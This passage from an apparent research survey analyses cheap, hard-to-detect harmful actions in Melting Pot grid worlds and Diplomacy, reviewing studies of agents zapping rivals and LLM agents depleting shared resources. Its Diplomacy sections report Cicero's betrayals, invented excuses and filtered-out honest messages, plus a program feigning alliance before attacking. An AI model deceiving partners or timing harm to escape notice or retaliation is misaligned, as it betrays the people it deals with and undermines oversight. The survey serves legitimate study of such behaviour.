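The harm ratio of zapping varies widely across Melting Pot's environments. Suppose that everyone earns food at the same steady rate and that the shooter loses one step of foraging by firing. A hit in Clean Up then makes the victim lose about 50 times as much food as the shooter, while a hit in Commons Harvest: Open makes the victim lose only about four times as much. In the two Commons Harvest maps with enclosed orchards, the victim can also lose its place inside, which may be a far greater loss than four steps of foraging.

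The ratio in Allelopathic Harvest is higher still because of the fine. The map has 348 berry plants, 116 in each of three colours, and an unripe berry ripens on each step with probability 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. If nobody replants and players eat every berry as soon as it ripens, the map produces about 400 berries in a 2,000-step episode, or 25 for each of the 16 players. Berries of a player's favourite colour are worth 2 points and others are worth 1, so a player that eats whatever it finds earns about 34 points. The 10-point fine takes nearly a third of that. The shooter gives up about 0.03 points of foraging to fire two shots, so the harm ratio is roughly 300. If players turned the whole map into a single colour, everyone would earn more and the ratio would fall to about 100.

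The first hit in Allelopathic Harvest also makes the second one easy, because it freezes the victim for 25 steps and the shooter can fire again after only 4. meltingpot-pz's *Allelopathic Harvest Open* calls the two stages "graduated sanctions", but players can use them without provocation, as with the orange mushrooms.

Territory has the most lasting harm. According to meltingpot-pz, the first hit freezes a player and the second removes it permanently, and the removed player's walls become unclaimed. Once the paint has dried, each painted wall earns its owner an average of 0.01 points per step, so a player with 20 walls and 1,000 steps left loses about 200 points to two shots. The shooter may gain from this, because it can paint the walls itself. Destroying a wall also takes two shots, and the owner loses about 10 points over the same period. Nobody can claim that wall again, so destroying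 it is a better sign of spite than removing a player, unless the attacker wanted a way through.

Sabotage is possible even in games with no weapon. In Coop Mining, two players who mine the same gold ore within three steps of each other get 8 points each. If a third player joins in, the ore reverts to its normal state and nobody scores. The miners can try again immediately, so one act of sabotage sets them back a few steps rather than the full 16 points. A saboteur that follows them around could keep them from getting any gold, but it would give up the ore it could have mined itself. The rules list no way to remove the saboteur.

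Other harms come from using up a shared resource. In Commons Harvest, an eaten apple grows back with a probability of 2.5 percent per step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.5 percent if there are two, and 0.1 percent if there is one. The average wait rises from 40 steps to 200 and then to 1,000, and once the last apple is gone, the patch never recovers. Each player still has a reason to eat the last apple, since another player may take it first. A player who returns later can't tell from the empty patch who emptied it.

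### Free harm in the matrix games

Fifteen of the 49 substrates belong to a family called "in the Matrix". Players walk around collecting coloured pieces, each of which stands for a move in a classic two-player game such as Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any player can fire a beam at another to start a round, and the target can't refuse. The mix of pieces a player holds determines how likely it is to play each move. Both players then leave the map for a while and return with one piece of each kind.

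In Chicken, those starting pieces let an actor harm another player without lowering its own average score. Two "doves" earn 3 points each, a "hawk" earns 5 against a dove and leaves it with 2, and two hawks earn nothing. A player that has just returned holds one hawk piece and one dove piece, so it plays each with equal odds. Against this player, the actor averages 2.5 points whether it plays dove, (3 + 2)/2, or hawk, (5 + 0)/2. The returning player averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 points if the actor plays dove, but only (2 + 0)/2 = 1 if the actor plays hawk.

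An actor can't become a pure hawk, because it keeps one dove piece. But the other player still earns about 2.1 points less if the actor collects five hawk pieces instead of five dove pieces. The same thing happens in Stag Hunt, where hunting stag earns a player 4 points if both players do it and nothing if only one does, while hunting hare always earns 2. Against a player that has just returned, the actor earns 2 points either way, but the other player earns about 1.4 points less if the actor collects five hare pieces instead of five stag pieces. Players can't see each other's pieces, so an actor can be confident of doing harm without lowering its own score only against a player that it has watched return.

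The Prisoner's Dilemma has no free harm of this kind, because defecting always earns the actor more points than cooperating. The actor gains between 1 and 2 points by defecting, and its partner loses between 3 and 4, so an agent that defects could be doing so only for the points.

In Pure Coordination: Arena, by contrast, all eight players look the same, so a victim can't identify anyone. But both players in a round always receive the same payoff, so even an anonymous actor that deliberately mismatches its partner loses exactly as many points as the partner does.

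### How many substrates qualify

A substrate counts as having a harmful action if one player can cut another's reward, take that player out of play, or ruin something that player needs. Eating food before someone else reaches it does not count, and neither does refusing to help. The action is cheap if, in some position that players could plausibly reach, the others lose at least three times what the actor loses before anyone reacts. It is hard to see or answer if, in such a position, a victim can't see the actor, can't tell which player acted, or has no way to hit back.

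Six substrates are purely competitive: Hidden Agenda, two Paintball games and three versions of rock-paper-scissors. They count only toward the first row, because harming the other side is the aim of these games.

| Does the substrate have... | Yes | Doubtful | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful action? | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| A cheap one? | 25 | 6 | 18 |
| A cheap one that is also hard to see or answer? | 8 | 17 | 24 |

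The two substrates without a harmful action are Fruit Market and Gift Refinements. Players there can refuse a trade or fail to return a gift, but the rules describe no way to take anything from another player. The three doubtful cases are the two smaller Chemistry games and Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric. In the Chemistry games, a player might carry off a molecule that others need. In the cooking game, the two cooks work on separate sides of the kitchen.

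The 25 substrates with a cheap harm are:

- Allelopathic Harvest, Boat Race, Clean Up, Coins, Coop Mining, Externality Mushrooms and Factory of the Commons
- all three Commons Harvest maps, all three Territory maps and all four Predator-Prey maps
- both versions of Chicken, Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Bach or Stravinsky (a game in which two players want to match but prefer different choices)

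Boat Race is on the list because Agapiou and colleagues write that flailing is "a bit less optimal" for the player that does it but causes large negative rewards for a paddling partner. The ratio of the partner's loss to the flailing player's depends on how long the partner keeps paddling, and the partner can limit its losses by stopping.

It is unclear whether players can harm each other cheaply in any of the four Chemistry games, because the rules don't show how much food the others lose when one player wastes energy. The two Collaborative Cooking maps for larger groups are also unclear. If every cook earns the same reward for each soup, a cook that blocks the kitchen loses as much as each of the others. The harm ratio is then 1 with two cooks, but up to 5 with six and up to 8 with nine. Harm is clearly not cheap in Daycare, because the child has to give up more than the parent loses.

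Eight substrates pass the last test: Clean Up, Externality Mushrooms, the three Commons Harvest maps and the three Territory maps. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, a player can shoot from behind. In Externality Mushrooms, the victims may be too far away to see what happened. In Territory, the victim never comes back.

The 17 doubtful cases in that row include the six where it is already uncertain whether harm is cheap. Allelopathic Harvest is doubtful because Agapiou and colleagues don't give the beam's range, which determines whether a shot from behind can go unseen. In Predator-Prey, a victim can see its attacker but has to wait 200 steps to respond. In Coop Mining, a victim can retaliate only if the saboteur also mines gold. In Factory of the Commons, it can retaliate only if it notices which machine someone used. The remaining four are eight-player matrix games, where a victim may recognise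 the culprit but has to find that player again.

These totals depend on how many versions of each game the designers chose to include. Counting maps that share the same rules only once leaves 24 sets of rules and barely changes the proportions. Of these sets, 22 have a harmful action, 14 have a cheap one, and 4 have a cheap one that is also hard to see or respond to. Leaving out the two Prisoner's Dilemma games, where cheap harm always benefits the actor, would reduce the 25 substrates to 23.

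The result would change much more under a stricter test that required an act to go unseen by every bystander as well as by the victim. None of the eight would then qualify in every position, because whether anyone sees the act depends on where the players are.

### From possible to frequent

A count based on the rules covers what players can do but not how often play reaches a position where they can do it, so it is not an opportunity rate.

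In meltingpot-pz's version of Clean Up, for example, the beam covers about nine squares, three long and three wide. If all seven players stood in random places and faced random directions, a given player would have someone in range to zap on about 83 of every 1,000 steps. On about 14 of those 83, the target would be facing away and far enough ahead not to see the shooter. On about 5, neither the target nor anyone else would see the shot.

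If the players used only half the map, the chances to zap someone would double to about 160, but the number of unseen shots would fall from 5 to about 2. A designer who shrinks a map to produce more conflict may therefore make secret attacks rarer. These estimates ignore walls and the habits of trained players, so a real measurement would require recorded games.

Frequency is also a poor guide to the size of the harm. A Clean Up player can return after 50 steps and be hit again, so there is no fixed limit on the number of hits. Removal in Territory is permanent, so at most eight players can be removed in a nine-player game. The opportunity rate may be much lower in Territory even though each harm is larger, which is a reason to report the typical loss alongside the rate.

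Whether anyone will retaliate also depends on the bots in each scenario. In four Commons Harvest scenarios, the bots never zap, and the designers produced some of them by penalising zapping during training. In six Territory scenarios, the bots do nothing. In any of these ten scenarios, a focal agent can zap a bot without being zapped back by it, although other focal agents may still respond.

Not all of that zapping would be antisocial. In Commons Harvest: Open, the pacifist bots overharvest, and Agapiou and colleagues recommend zapping them to protect the apples. An agent that does this harms a bot but helps the group, so anyone counting zaps would need to record what the victim was doing at the time.

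Other scenarios make retaliation severe. One version of the Prisoner's Dilemma places a single focal agent among seven bots. Each bot cooperates until a player defects against it, then defects against everyone for the rest of the episode, so it doesn't need to recognise the culprit. Its defections can set off the other bots, so one harmful act could lead the whole group to defect and leave the focal agent with nobody to cooperate with.

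Retaliation also becomes less likely as an episode nears its end. Allelopathic Harvest always ends after 2,000 steps and Boat Race after eight races, so an agent that keeps track of time can harm others at the end, when they have no time to retaliate. Coins and most of the matrix games end at a random point after a minimum length, which makes this much harder to time.

### Background-population return

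The suite's designers saw that a score based on focal returns could hide harm to other players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) proposed the background players' average return as a secondary measure, to check whether the focal agents' arrival makes them worse off. It suggested that this measure might indicate how trained agents would affect people. Agapiou and colleagues repeated the proposal in 2022 but kept focal return as the main score. They rejected total return partly because it is always zero in a zero-sum game.

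At least one later study has reported the measure. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. By the count above, all four let agents harm others at little loss to themselves. The organisers ran the agents of 23 teams on 51 new scenarios, for 80 episodes each, and ranked the teams by focal return. They then examined background returns for the top 12 teams and found that high focal returns often coincided with poor returns for the bots. The problem was worse among teams that wrote their agents' rules by hand than among those that used reinforcement learning.

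The recordings included a Territory game in which two focal agents removed the only background player and then shared the map. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several measures of welfare would have better discouraged such behaviour. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* plots focal and background returns separately for each of the four substrates.

The measure has not replaced focal return in later work on the same contest. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses the contest entries' focal returns to build profiles of agents' cooperative abilities.

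A low background return does not prove harm. The bots may do badly because the focal agents zap them, because the focal agents collect food faster, or because the designers gave the bots a poor strategy. Researchers could separate these causes by rerunning each scenario with the same focal agents but without their zapping action. The difference in the bots' return would show roughly how much the zapping lowered it, if the agents otherwise behaved as before.

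Even that comparison would miss some attacks. The idle bots in Territory never paint a wall, so they earn nothing whether or not someone removes them. A focal agent could eliminate all eight in a single episode, and the background return would still be zero. This isn't harm if harm means lost reward, but eliminating harmless strangers is exactly the kind of behaviour the measure was meant to reveal. Background return also leaves out anything focal agents do to each other, which matters most in resident scenarios, where most of the possible victims are focal agents.

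## What agents do with harmful actions in grid worlds

In most studies of harmful behaviour in grid worlds, the harmful action is zapping another agent with a beam, which early papers call tagging. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples that are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed delay. Two hits from the beam remove a player for a set time. Neither player gains or loses points from the hit itself, so the shooter gives up only the time it spends aiming and firing.

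The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and measured how often the agents fired. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. If apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, agents didn't learn to attack.

This pattern suggests that the agents attacked for gain, since removing a rival helps an agent only if the rival would have eaten apples that the agent could use. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, which is consistent with this motive because the extra apples come only after the rival is gone. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. An agent with a smaller network may therefore fire less only because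 it hasn't learned to aim.

Some of the firing may have been self-protection. When the researchers matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones, most of the resulting social dilemmas had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that never fired at an aggressive rival did worse than one that fired back, because it never had the apples to itself. Agents could therefore benefit from firing both for gain and for self-protection, and the firing rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

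The firing rate divides shots by the time both players were in the game, whether or not the rival was in the beam's path, so it also doesn't measure how often agents fired when they had the chance to hit a rival. During training, agents chose at random at least a tenth of the time, and one of their eight actions was the beam, so an agent that had learned never to fire would still have fired on about 1.25 percent of training steps.

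### Tagging to keep others away from food

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) gave the beam to 12 agents in a game much like Commons Harvest. A hit removed an agent for 25 steps. The researchers tracked "peace", the average number of agents in the game per step. Each hit in a 1,000-step episode lowers peace by 0.025, so a value of 11 means about 40 hits.

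For roughly the first 900 episodes of training, the agents learned to stop tagging, which took a little foraging time and gained them nothing while apples were plentiful. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned to tag rivals to keep them from the remaining apples, and later did so even when apples were less scarce. The harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level, because tagging removed agents from the game and gave the apples time to grow back.

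The total harvest was therefore about as high in the violent late period as in the peaceful early one, so it would not have revealed the rise in violence. Tagging harmed the agent it hit but left everyone with more food. When Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the tagging action, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

There is good evidence that tagging benefited the taggers. In one experiment, only one of the 12 agents could tag. It drove the others out of a small part of the map and kept the apples there growing, while the others depleted most of the rest of the map. The tagger earned more than they did. In another comparison, late in training, a tagging agent earned more than a non-tagging one regardless of how many others tagged, although the group did best when seven players did not tag.

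The design also makes retaliation an unlikely explanation. The agents' networks had no memory and received only the current image, in which every other player was the same shade of red, so an agent that came back after 25 steps could not identify who had tagged it. This made tagging hard to punish, since a victim could attack only whoever happened to be nearby.

### Rewards for punishing

Other researchers have rewarded agents for hitting particular targets. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and an agent that ate it got only 1 point per berry starting 100 steps later. When an agent fired the beam at another player, the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. The harm ratio was therefore 1.75, which is below the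 threshold of three used for Melting Pot above, so the harm doesn't count as cheap.

In some runs the game also had a taboo. Eating a forbidden berry marked a player by changing its colour, and anyone who hit a marked player received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Agents soon stopped hitting unmarked players, fastest in the runs with no taboo, where hitting never brought a net gain. Hits on marked players rose as agents got better at aiming, then fell as agents learned to avoid the forbidden berries.

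Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, gave the agents more practice. They then ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with only the useful taboo, even though they had two kinds to avoid instead of one. The group's total reward was also higher, but only in the middle of training.

Gain is enough to explain these hits, even though they look like punishment, because the game decided who was guilty and rewarded the shooter with points. But some groups with only the useful taboo later went back to hitting unmarked players, losing 20 points each time, which neither gain nor punishment explains. Köster and colleagues note that such lapses are common in deep reinforcement learning and leave the cause open. A researcher who tested a group during a lapse could easily have mistaken it for spite.

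Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, instead built a motive for zapping into the agents. Each agent used a shared record of who had zapped whom to learn to predict which players the group would zap. It received a bonus for zapping in line with the prediction and a penalty twice as large for zapping against it. The games were variants of Allelopathic Harvest and Clean Up in which a player's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and grey usually means it has been living off others' work.

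Groups with this motive earned more in both games, though their number of zaps per episode stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up. The researchers concluded that the improvement came from how the agents used zapping. When they compared how likely players of each colour were to be hit in Allelopathic Harvest, they found stronger pressure against free riding and against planting a colour other than the group's main one.

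At least some of the zapping therefore worked as punishment, which is detectable because the data include the target's recent actions. But agents also zapped each other to compete for food, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first "norms" may have been as simple as zapping anyone near a visible berry. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred, and enforced that choice.

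The bonus also comes close to what Macé and colleagues call spite, since it rewards an agent for hurting a disapproved player even if the punishment prevents nothing. But the group could see what these agents did, so the results are weak evidence of how they would act unseen.

The study's method is well suited to measuring how often agents take opportunities to harm each other. It defines a "sanctioning opportunity" as any moment when one agent has another within range, and it records whether the agent fired. With estimates of retaliation and of the reward an agent loses by firing, the same record would show both how often cheap, unpunished opportunities arise and how often agents take them. The researchers plot total zaps per episode, which could rise just because agents spend more time near each other.

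### Harm from incompetence

Many of the Melting Pot baseline agents did badly without any sign that they aimed to harm others. Agapiou and colleagues trained several kinds of agent for a billion steps each, including some rewarded for the group's average return. None learned to cooperate in Coins, though all scored far above an agent that moved at random.

A random agent takes some of its partner's coins by accident, but it scores low mainly because its partner takes its coins. A player that takes *a* coins and loses *b* of its own to its partner scores *a* − 2*b*, so two equally fast players that ignore colour both score about zero. But if a random agent takes 10 coins while a greedy partner takes 100, and half the coins each player takes are the other's colour, the random agent scores −90 and its partner loses only 10 points to it. The random agent's accidental thefts can also provoke partners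 that retaliate.

The random agent's score also made the trained agents look better than they were. Agapiou and colleagues rescale returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose the random agent is the worst, with −90, the best agent scores 30, and a trained agent that takes every coin it can reach scores 0. The trained agent's rescaled score is then 0.75, even though it never cooperates. The researchers noticed the problem by watching the agents play.

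Collaborative Cooking gives clearer evidence of harm from incompetence. In one scenario, the random agent did better than every trained agent because it stayed out of the skilled bots' way, while the trained agents obstructed them. This lowered the trained agents' own score too, so neither gain nor punishment explains the harm well.

In the 2023 contest, by contrast, skilled design helped teams win at the bots' expense. Eight of the 23 teams in the final round beat the best published baseline. The highest-ranked entry used hand-written rules, which according to Trivedi and colleagues included a way to tell focal players from background players. An agent that can tell them apart can cooperate with its own team and treat everyone else as a rival. The organisers had expected learning agents not to exploit the distinction and had not planned for hand-written agents.

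The agents attacked bots for gain, since the bots' losses did not count in the ranking. The recorded attack on the lone bot in Territory shows that agents took opportunities like this, but not how often they declined them.

### Language models in Commons Harvest

Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, had language models play Commons Harvest from written descriptions of the map. GPT-4 chose the actions and GPT-3.5 did most of the other work, so the results come from models far weaker than those of 2026. Agents could "immobilize" a named player, which removed the target from the game for five steps if the shot hit. The researchers ran each setting ten times and counted both attacks and hits.

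With three language-model agents and no bots, agents told to be cooperative attacked least and earned least. Agents with no assigned personality earned most and were among those that attacked most. Mosquera and colleagues attribute the difference in earnings mainly to the attacks. Attacks might have helped by keeping some players away from the apples, as in the 2017 experiments, but the researchers did not test this. Agents moved toward the last apple of a tree about equally often whatever their instructions, so those told to be cooperative were no more careful with the food.

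In another setting, two language-model agents met two trained bots that overharvested and attacked. The agents had a reason to shoot the bots, since doing so could have protected the trees, but the bots attacked almost five times as often as the agents did. Many of the bots' shots were at nobody, because they fired more when they could see no apples. The agents' shots were more than twice as likely to hit, so the bots landed less than two and a half times as many hits, and the difference in harm was smaller than the difference in attacks.

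The agents sometimes shot players that were taking apples from the same tree, which could have been competition or an attempt to save the tree. The paper's text contradicts one of its captions about whether the agents or the bots took more of the trees' last apples, so it is unclear whether the agents were attacking the players that did the most damage.

The best evidence of selective attacks comes from a setting in which the researchers told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish and a danger to the apples. The other two aimed 86 percent of their attacks at Pedro, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They may have been trying to protect the orchard, or acting on what the researchers had told them about Pedro. Giving the same warning about a player that harvested carefully would help distinguish these explanations.

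More recent models also struggle to preserve a shared resource. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. Teams of five copies of one model played five rounds on the same map, and each agent kept notes between rounds. Every team eventually exhausted the apples in Commons Harvest. In mixed teams, one cooperative agent could keep the river in Clean Up clean enough for apples to grow, though this lowered its own return, but it could not prevent the apples in Commons Harvest from running out.

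Even the strongest model wrote about the conflict between individual and group interests in its notes and still ended up depleting the apples or being exploited, so failure to recognise the problem does not fully explain the result. The model may have taken apples for gain, or because it expected others to take them first. Its notes could help researchers distinguish these motives, an advantage over agents that leave only a record of their moves, although they may not reveal everything behind its choices.

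In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to control the players instead of choosing each move themselves. Ten players ran the same program, and the models' task was to maximise the average reward. When the feedback after each attempt contained only that average, the models wrote elaborate combat systems for Gathering. When it also included measures such as equality and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked.

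According to Gallego, the combat systems wasted moves. The players were also attacking copies of themselves whose rewards counted equally toward the score. The attacks look more like a poor strategy than an attempt to gain something or a response to bad behaviour. The models may have written the combat systems because players in most games with weapons are opponents, but the experiment does not test this.

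### What returns leave out

The average return in Gathering barely reflected this difference. The group's reward per step was 3.47 with the simple feedback and 3.53 with the fuller feedback for Claude, and 4.58 and 4.59 for Gemini. Gallego discovered the combat systems by reading the code. The main results include efficiency, equality and sustainability for every setting but not peace, the only one of the four measures that directly reflects players being knocked out.

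Very low returns can be just as ambiguous. In the version of Cleanup used in the same study, a player loses 1 point for cleaning the river or for firing a penalty beam, which takes 50 points from its target. The worst result from Claude's first attempts was −7.9 points per step for the group, or −7,900 over an episode. If nobody ate any apples, ten players could reach that total by wasting effort, with each cleaning on 79 percent of steps, or by doing a great deal of harm, with about 155 penalty shots hitting their targets.

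Published results often don't show how many chances each agent had to harm another, or whether it acted on them. For example, Guo and colleagues' main results for single-model teams are returns and the number of hidden rules that agents discovered, which measure how well a team did and how much it learned about the game.

*Melting Pot Cohort 68* (Parreño, Francis and colleagues, 2024), a small student project, trained agents in Commons Harvest without the zapping action and found that they performed about 10 percent below the project's ordinary agents. This is consistent with the 2017 result that agents without tagging used up their food. But the students call their conclusions preliminary, and their agents were so poorly trained that most test runs ended with every apple gone.

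The students also varied how long agents had to wait between zaps, from 1 step to 2,000, and ran 15 episodes for each setting. Earnings often became less equal after about 1,500 steps, especially among agents trained with scarce apples. The students suggested that some agents might be colluding against others, but a few agents could produce the same inequality without colluding, by zapping their neighbours or standing near the last apples. The students did not measure zapping, so they could not check.

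## Diplomacy and hidden-role games

Diplomacy is a board game about a war between seven European powers. Unlike most grid worlds, it lets players negotiate before they act, so an agent can harm another by breaking a promise as well as by attacking.

Players compete for 34 supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how a turn works. Players first negotiate privately in pairs. They then secretly write one order for each army and fleet they control, and all orders are revealed at once. A unit can support another player's unit, and an attacker usually needs support to push a defender out of a province. Players therefore spend much of their time asking for help and promising it, but the rules don't bind them to their promises.

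In Diplomacy, everyone can see whose unit attacked where, so a victim always knows who attacked it. Lies are harder to trace, because only the player that received a private promise can check it against the orders. If France privately persuades Germany to attack England, the orders show only the German attack.

A victim's ability to retaliate depends on how many units it has left and how much time remains. A player with one surviving army can do little damage, and an attacker can avoid retaliation by striking just before a known last turn, as in Allelopathic Harvest. Many AI experiments have a known last turn because they stop at a fixed date to save money. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, uses a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China that normally ends after 20 rounds if nobody has won.

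### One betrayal, worked through

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, describes a betrayal by Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Bakhtin and colleagues built at Meta. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then told England it would help defend that sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

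Suppose the players' chances of winning were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | France | England | Germany | Other four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France supports England as promised | 20% | 20% | 15% | 45% |
| France betrays England and nobody reacts | 23% | 12% | 20% | 45% |
| France betrays England and England retaliates | 21% | 11% | 21% | 47% |

If keeping the promise is the reference action, the harm H is the 8 points that England loses before anyone reacts. France's own loss c is −3, because it gains 3 points. The retaliation loss p is 2, which leaves France with a net gain of 1 point. If England had only one unit left, or if this were the last turn, p would be close to zero and France would keep all 3 points.

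Detectability (D) depends on what England is trying to find out. The orders show that Germany attacked and that France did not help, so D is 1 for both facts. They don't show who encouraged Germany. With five possible culprits, a random guess would be right 20 percent of the time. If England can use the missing French support to guess correctly 60 percent of the time, D for the culprit's identity is 0.5.

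### Why most harm pays

Only one player can win a game of Diplomacy outright, so the players' chances of winning always add up to the same total. A move that raises France's chance by 3 points must lower the other players' combined chance by 3 points. An agent that cares only about winning will therefore harm others constantly, and a betrayal that improves its chance of winning is almost no evidence of spite.

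A harmful move that lowers the actor's own chance of winning would be more informative, but it is also hard to interpret. If the actor's chance falls by c and its victims' chances fall by a total of H, some third player's chance must rise by H + c. For example, a nearly beaten player might hand its last supply centres to one enemy to stop another from winning, either out of revenge or to return an earlier favour.

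In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) measured how much agents gain by breaking agreements. Their agents could sign simple contracts, including a peace contract. An agent broke the peace contract if it tried to enter a province its partner occupied, if it entered or held one of its partner's supply centres, or if it helped another unit do either. Agents that broke agreements won almost three times as often as those that never did.

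Retaliation removed most of that advantage. When most agents punished contract-breakers, simple contract-breakers won less often than agents that kept their agreements. An agent optimised to exploit the punishers broke its agreements very rarely and retained only a slight advantage. But punishing others also hurt the punisher, so a population of punishers was not completely stable if its members could keep learning.

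*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring of Diplomacy. Each Winter, a player receives one point for every supply centre it holds, minus one for every unit it has on the board. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no overall winner, and each player tries to maximise its own points. All players can therefore do well by disarming, although a player that disarms may lose its centres to one that didn't.

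The timing of an attack now affects whether it pays. Suppose a player keeps an extra unit through two Winters, which costs 2 points, and uses it to capture a centre:

| Winters in which the captured centre still counts | Attacker's net result | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

The early attack is profitable, so greed could explain it. An attack with two Winters of scoring left neither gains nor loses the attacker points, as in the Prisoner's Delight when c is zero. An agent that understands the scoring and attacks even later gives up points to hurt someone, which would be better evidence of spite than almost anything in the standard game. However, the harm ratio of that attack is only 1, so the attacker loses as many points as the victim.

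Mukobi and colleagues also proved that peace can be stable on a simplified map with at least six players. If everyone disarms in the same year and punishes anyone who attacks, no player gains by breaking the peace. The exception is disarming two years before the final year, because an attacker can then capture enough undefended centres before the others can retaliate.

The study tested language models from 2023 in ten-year games, with five games in each setting. The models captured fewer supply centres from each other than in standard Diplomacy, which suggests that much of the fighting in the standard game comes from its scoring. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher group welfare than players moving at random, but many of the other models did not.

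The peaceful models were also easy to exploit. The researchers built an attacker that used GPT-4 to act peacefully until the others had disarmed or three game years had passed, then switched to a program trained to win standard Diplomacy, and finally disarmed to collect points. One attacker was enough to exploit the rest, which kept assuming its motives were peaceful long after it had started attacking. Their failure to respond shows that harm can go unpunished even when everyone can see who did it. The attacker's behaviour is not evidence of spite, because the researchers programmed it.

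### Did Cicero deceive?

Cicero played 40 anonymous online games of standard Diplomacy against 82 people in 2022. It scored 25.8 percent on average, while its opponents averaged 12.4 percent. Before writing a message, it planned moves for itself and the recipient, and the message was supposed to match that plan. Experts reviewed unfiltered messages from 126 situations and judged about 93 percent of the messages consistent with the plan. Cicero then used a filter to detect messages that contradicted the plan, and in a separate test the filter caught 65 percent of them. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful", though they acknowledged that it sometimes contradicted its plans.

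*AI Deception* disputes this description. Besides the North Sea betrayal, it reports that Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

One defence is that Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so each promise could have matched its plan at the time, even if the plan later changed. *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that this is technically possible even in the North Sea case but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. The post's test is whether Cicero's words and actions together misled the other player. That is the right test for measuring harm, because England loses the same amount whether or not the promise matched Cicero's plan when it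 was made. The plan at that time still matters for judging Cicero's motive.

The honesty training also covered only Cicero's planned moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that it usually stopped writing to a player once it had decided to betray them. Another filter rejected honest messages that would have revealed the attack. After a move its partner disliked, Cicero often apologised and claimed it had not seen the partner's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it copied this excuse from human players. The excuse and the story about a girlfriend were not about planned moves, so checking messages against the plan would not necessarily have caught them.

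Counting false messages would also miss deception without words. Zijlstra played against Diplodocus, another Meta program, in a version of Diplomacy that bans communication. Diplodocus repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when they didn't need it, which looked like an offer of alliance. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left an opening, Diplodocus attacked.

None of these examples shows how often Cicero misled people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) provides some numbers from 24 games, in which people filled 69 of the places and copies of Cicero filled 99. The players knew an AI was taking part. The paper counts a commitment as broken when a player said it would make a particular move and then left that move out of its final orders.

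| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Cicero looks more honest than people in this table partly because it wrote about twice as many messages. Cicero broke an estimated 1.3 commitments per game, and each human player broke 1.4. These estimates are rough because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it missed 29 percent of the real ones. The software also could not detect broken promises of a general alliance. The evidence supports the claim that Cicero deceived people, but not the claim that it was unusually treacherous for a Diplomacy player.

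The human players also labelled their own deliberate lies, which made up 5.3 percent of their messages to Cicero and 2.0 percent of those to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest people lied to Cicero more because they thought it would not hold a grudge. If so, people harmed others more readily when they expected less retaliation. But the broken commitments do not show the same pattern.

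### Can the victim tell?

People rarely recognised lies in these games. They marked 162 messages from other humans as lies but caught only 5 of the 45 real ones. Marking the same number of messages at random would have caught about 3. They were also twice as suspicious of Cicero's messages as of other people's, even though Cicero broke fewer commitments per message. Suspicion this inaccurate can lead players to punish honest partners and leave liars unpunished.

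*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) found that sudden changes in the politeness, positive tone and structured argument of human Diplomacy players' messages often came before a betrayal. A program that used these clues predicted imminent betrayals better than the players did. AI agents may not show the same signs, particularly if they go silent, as Cicero did.

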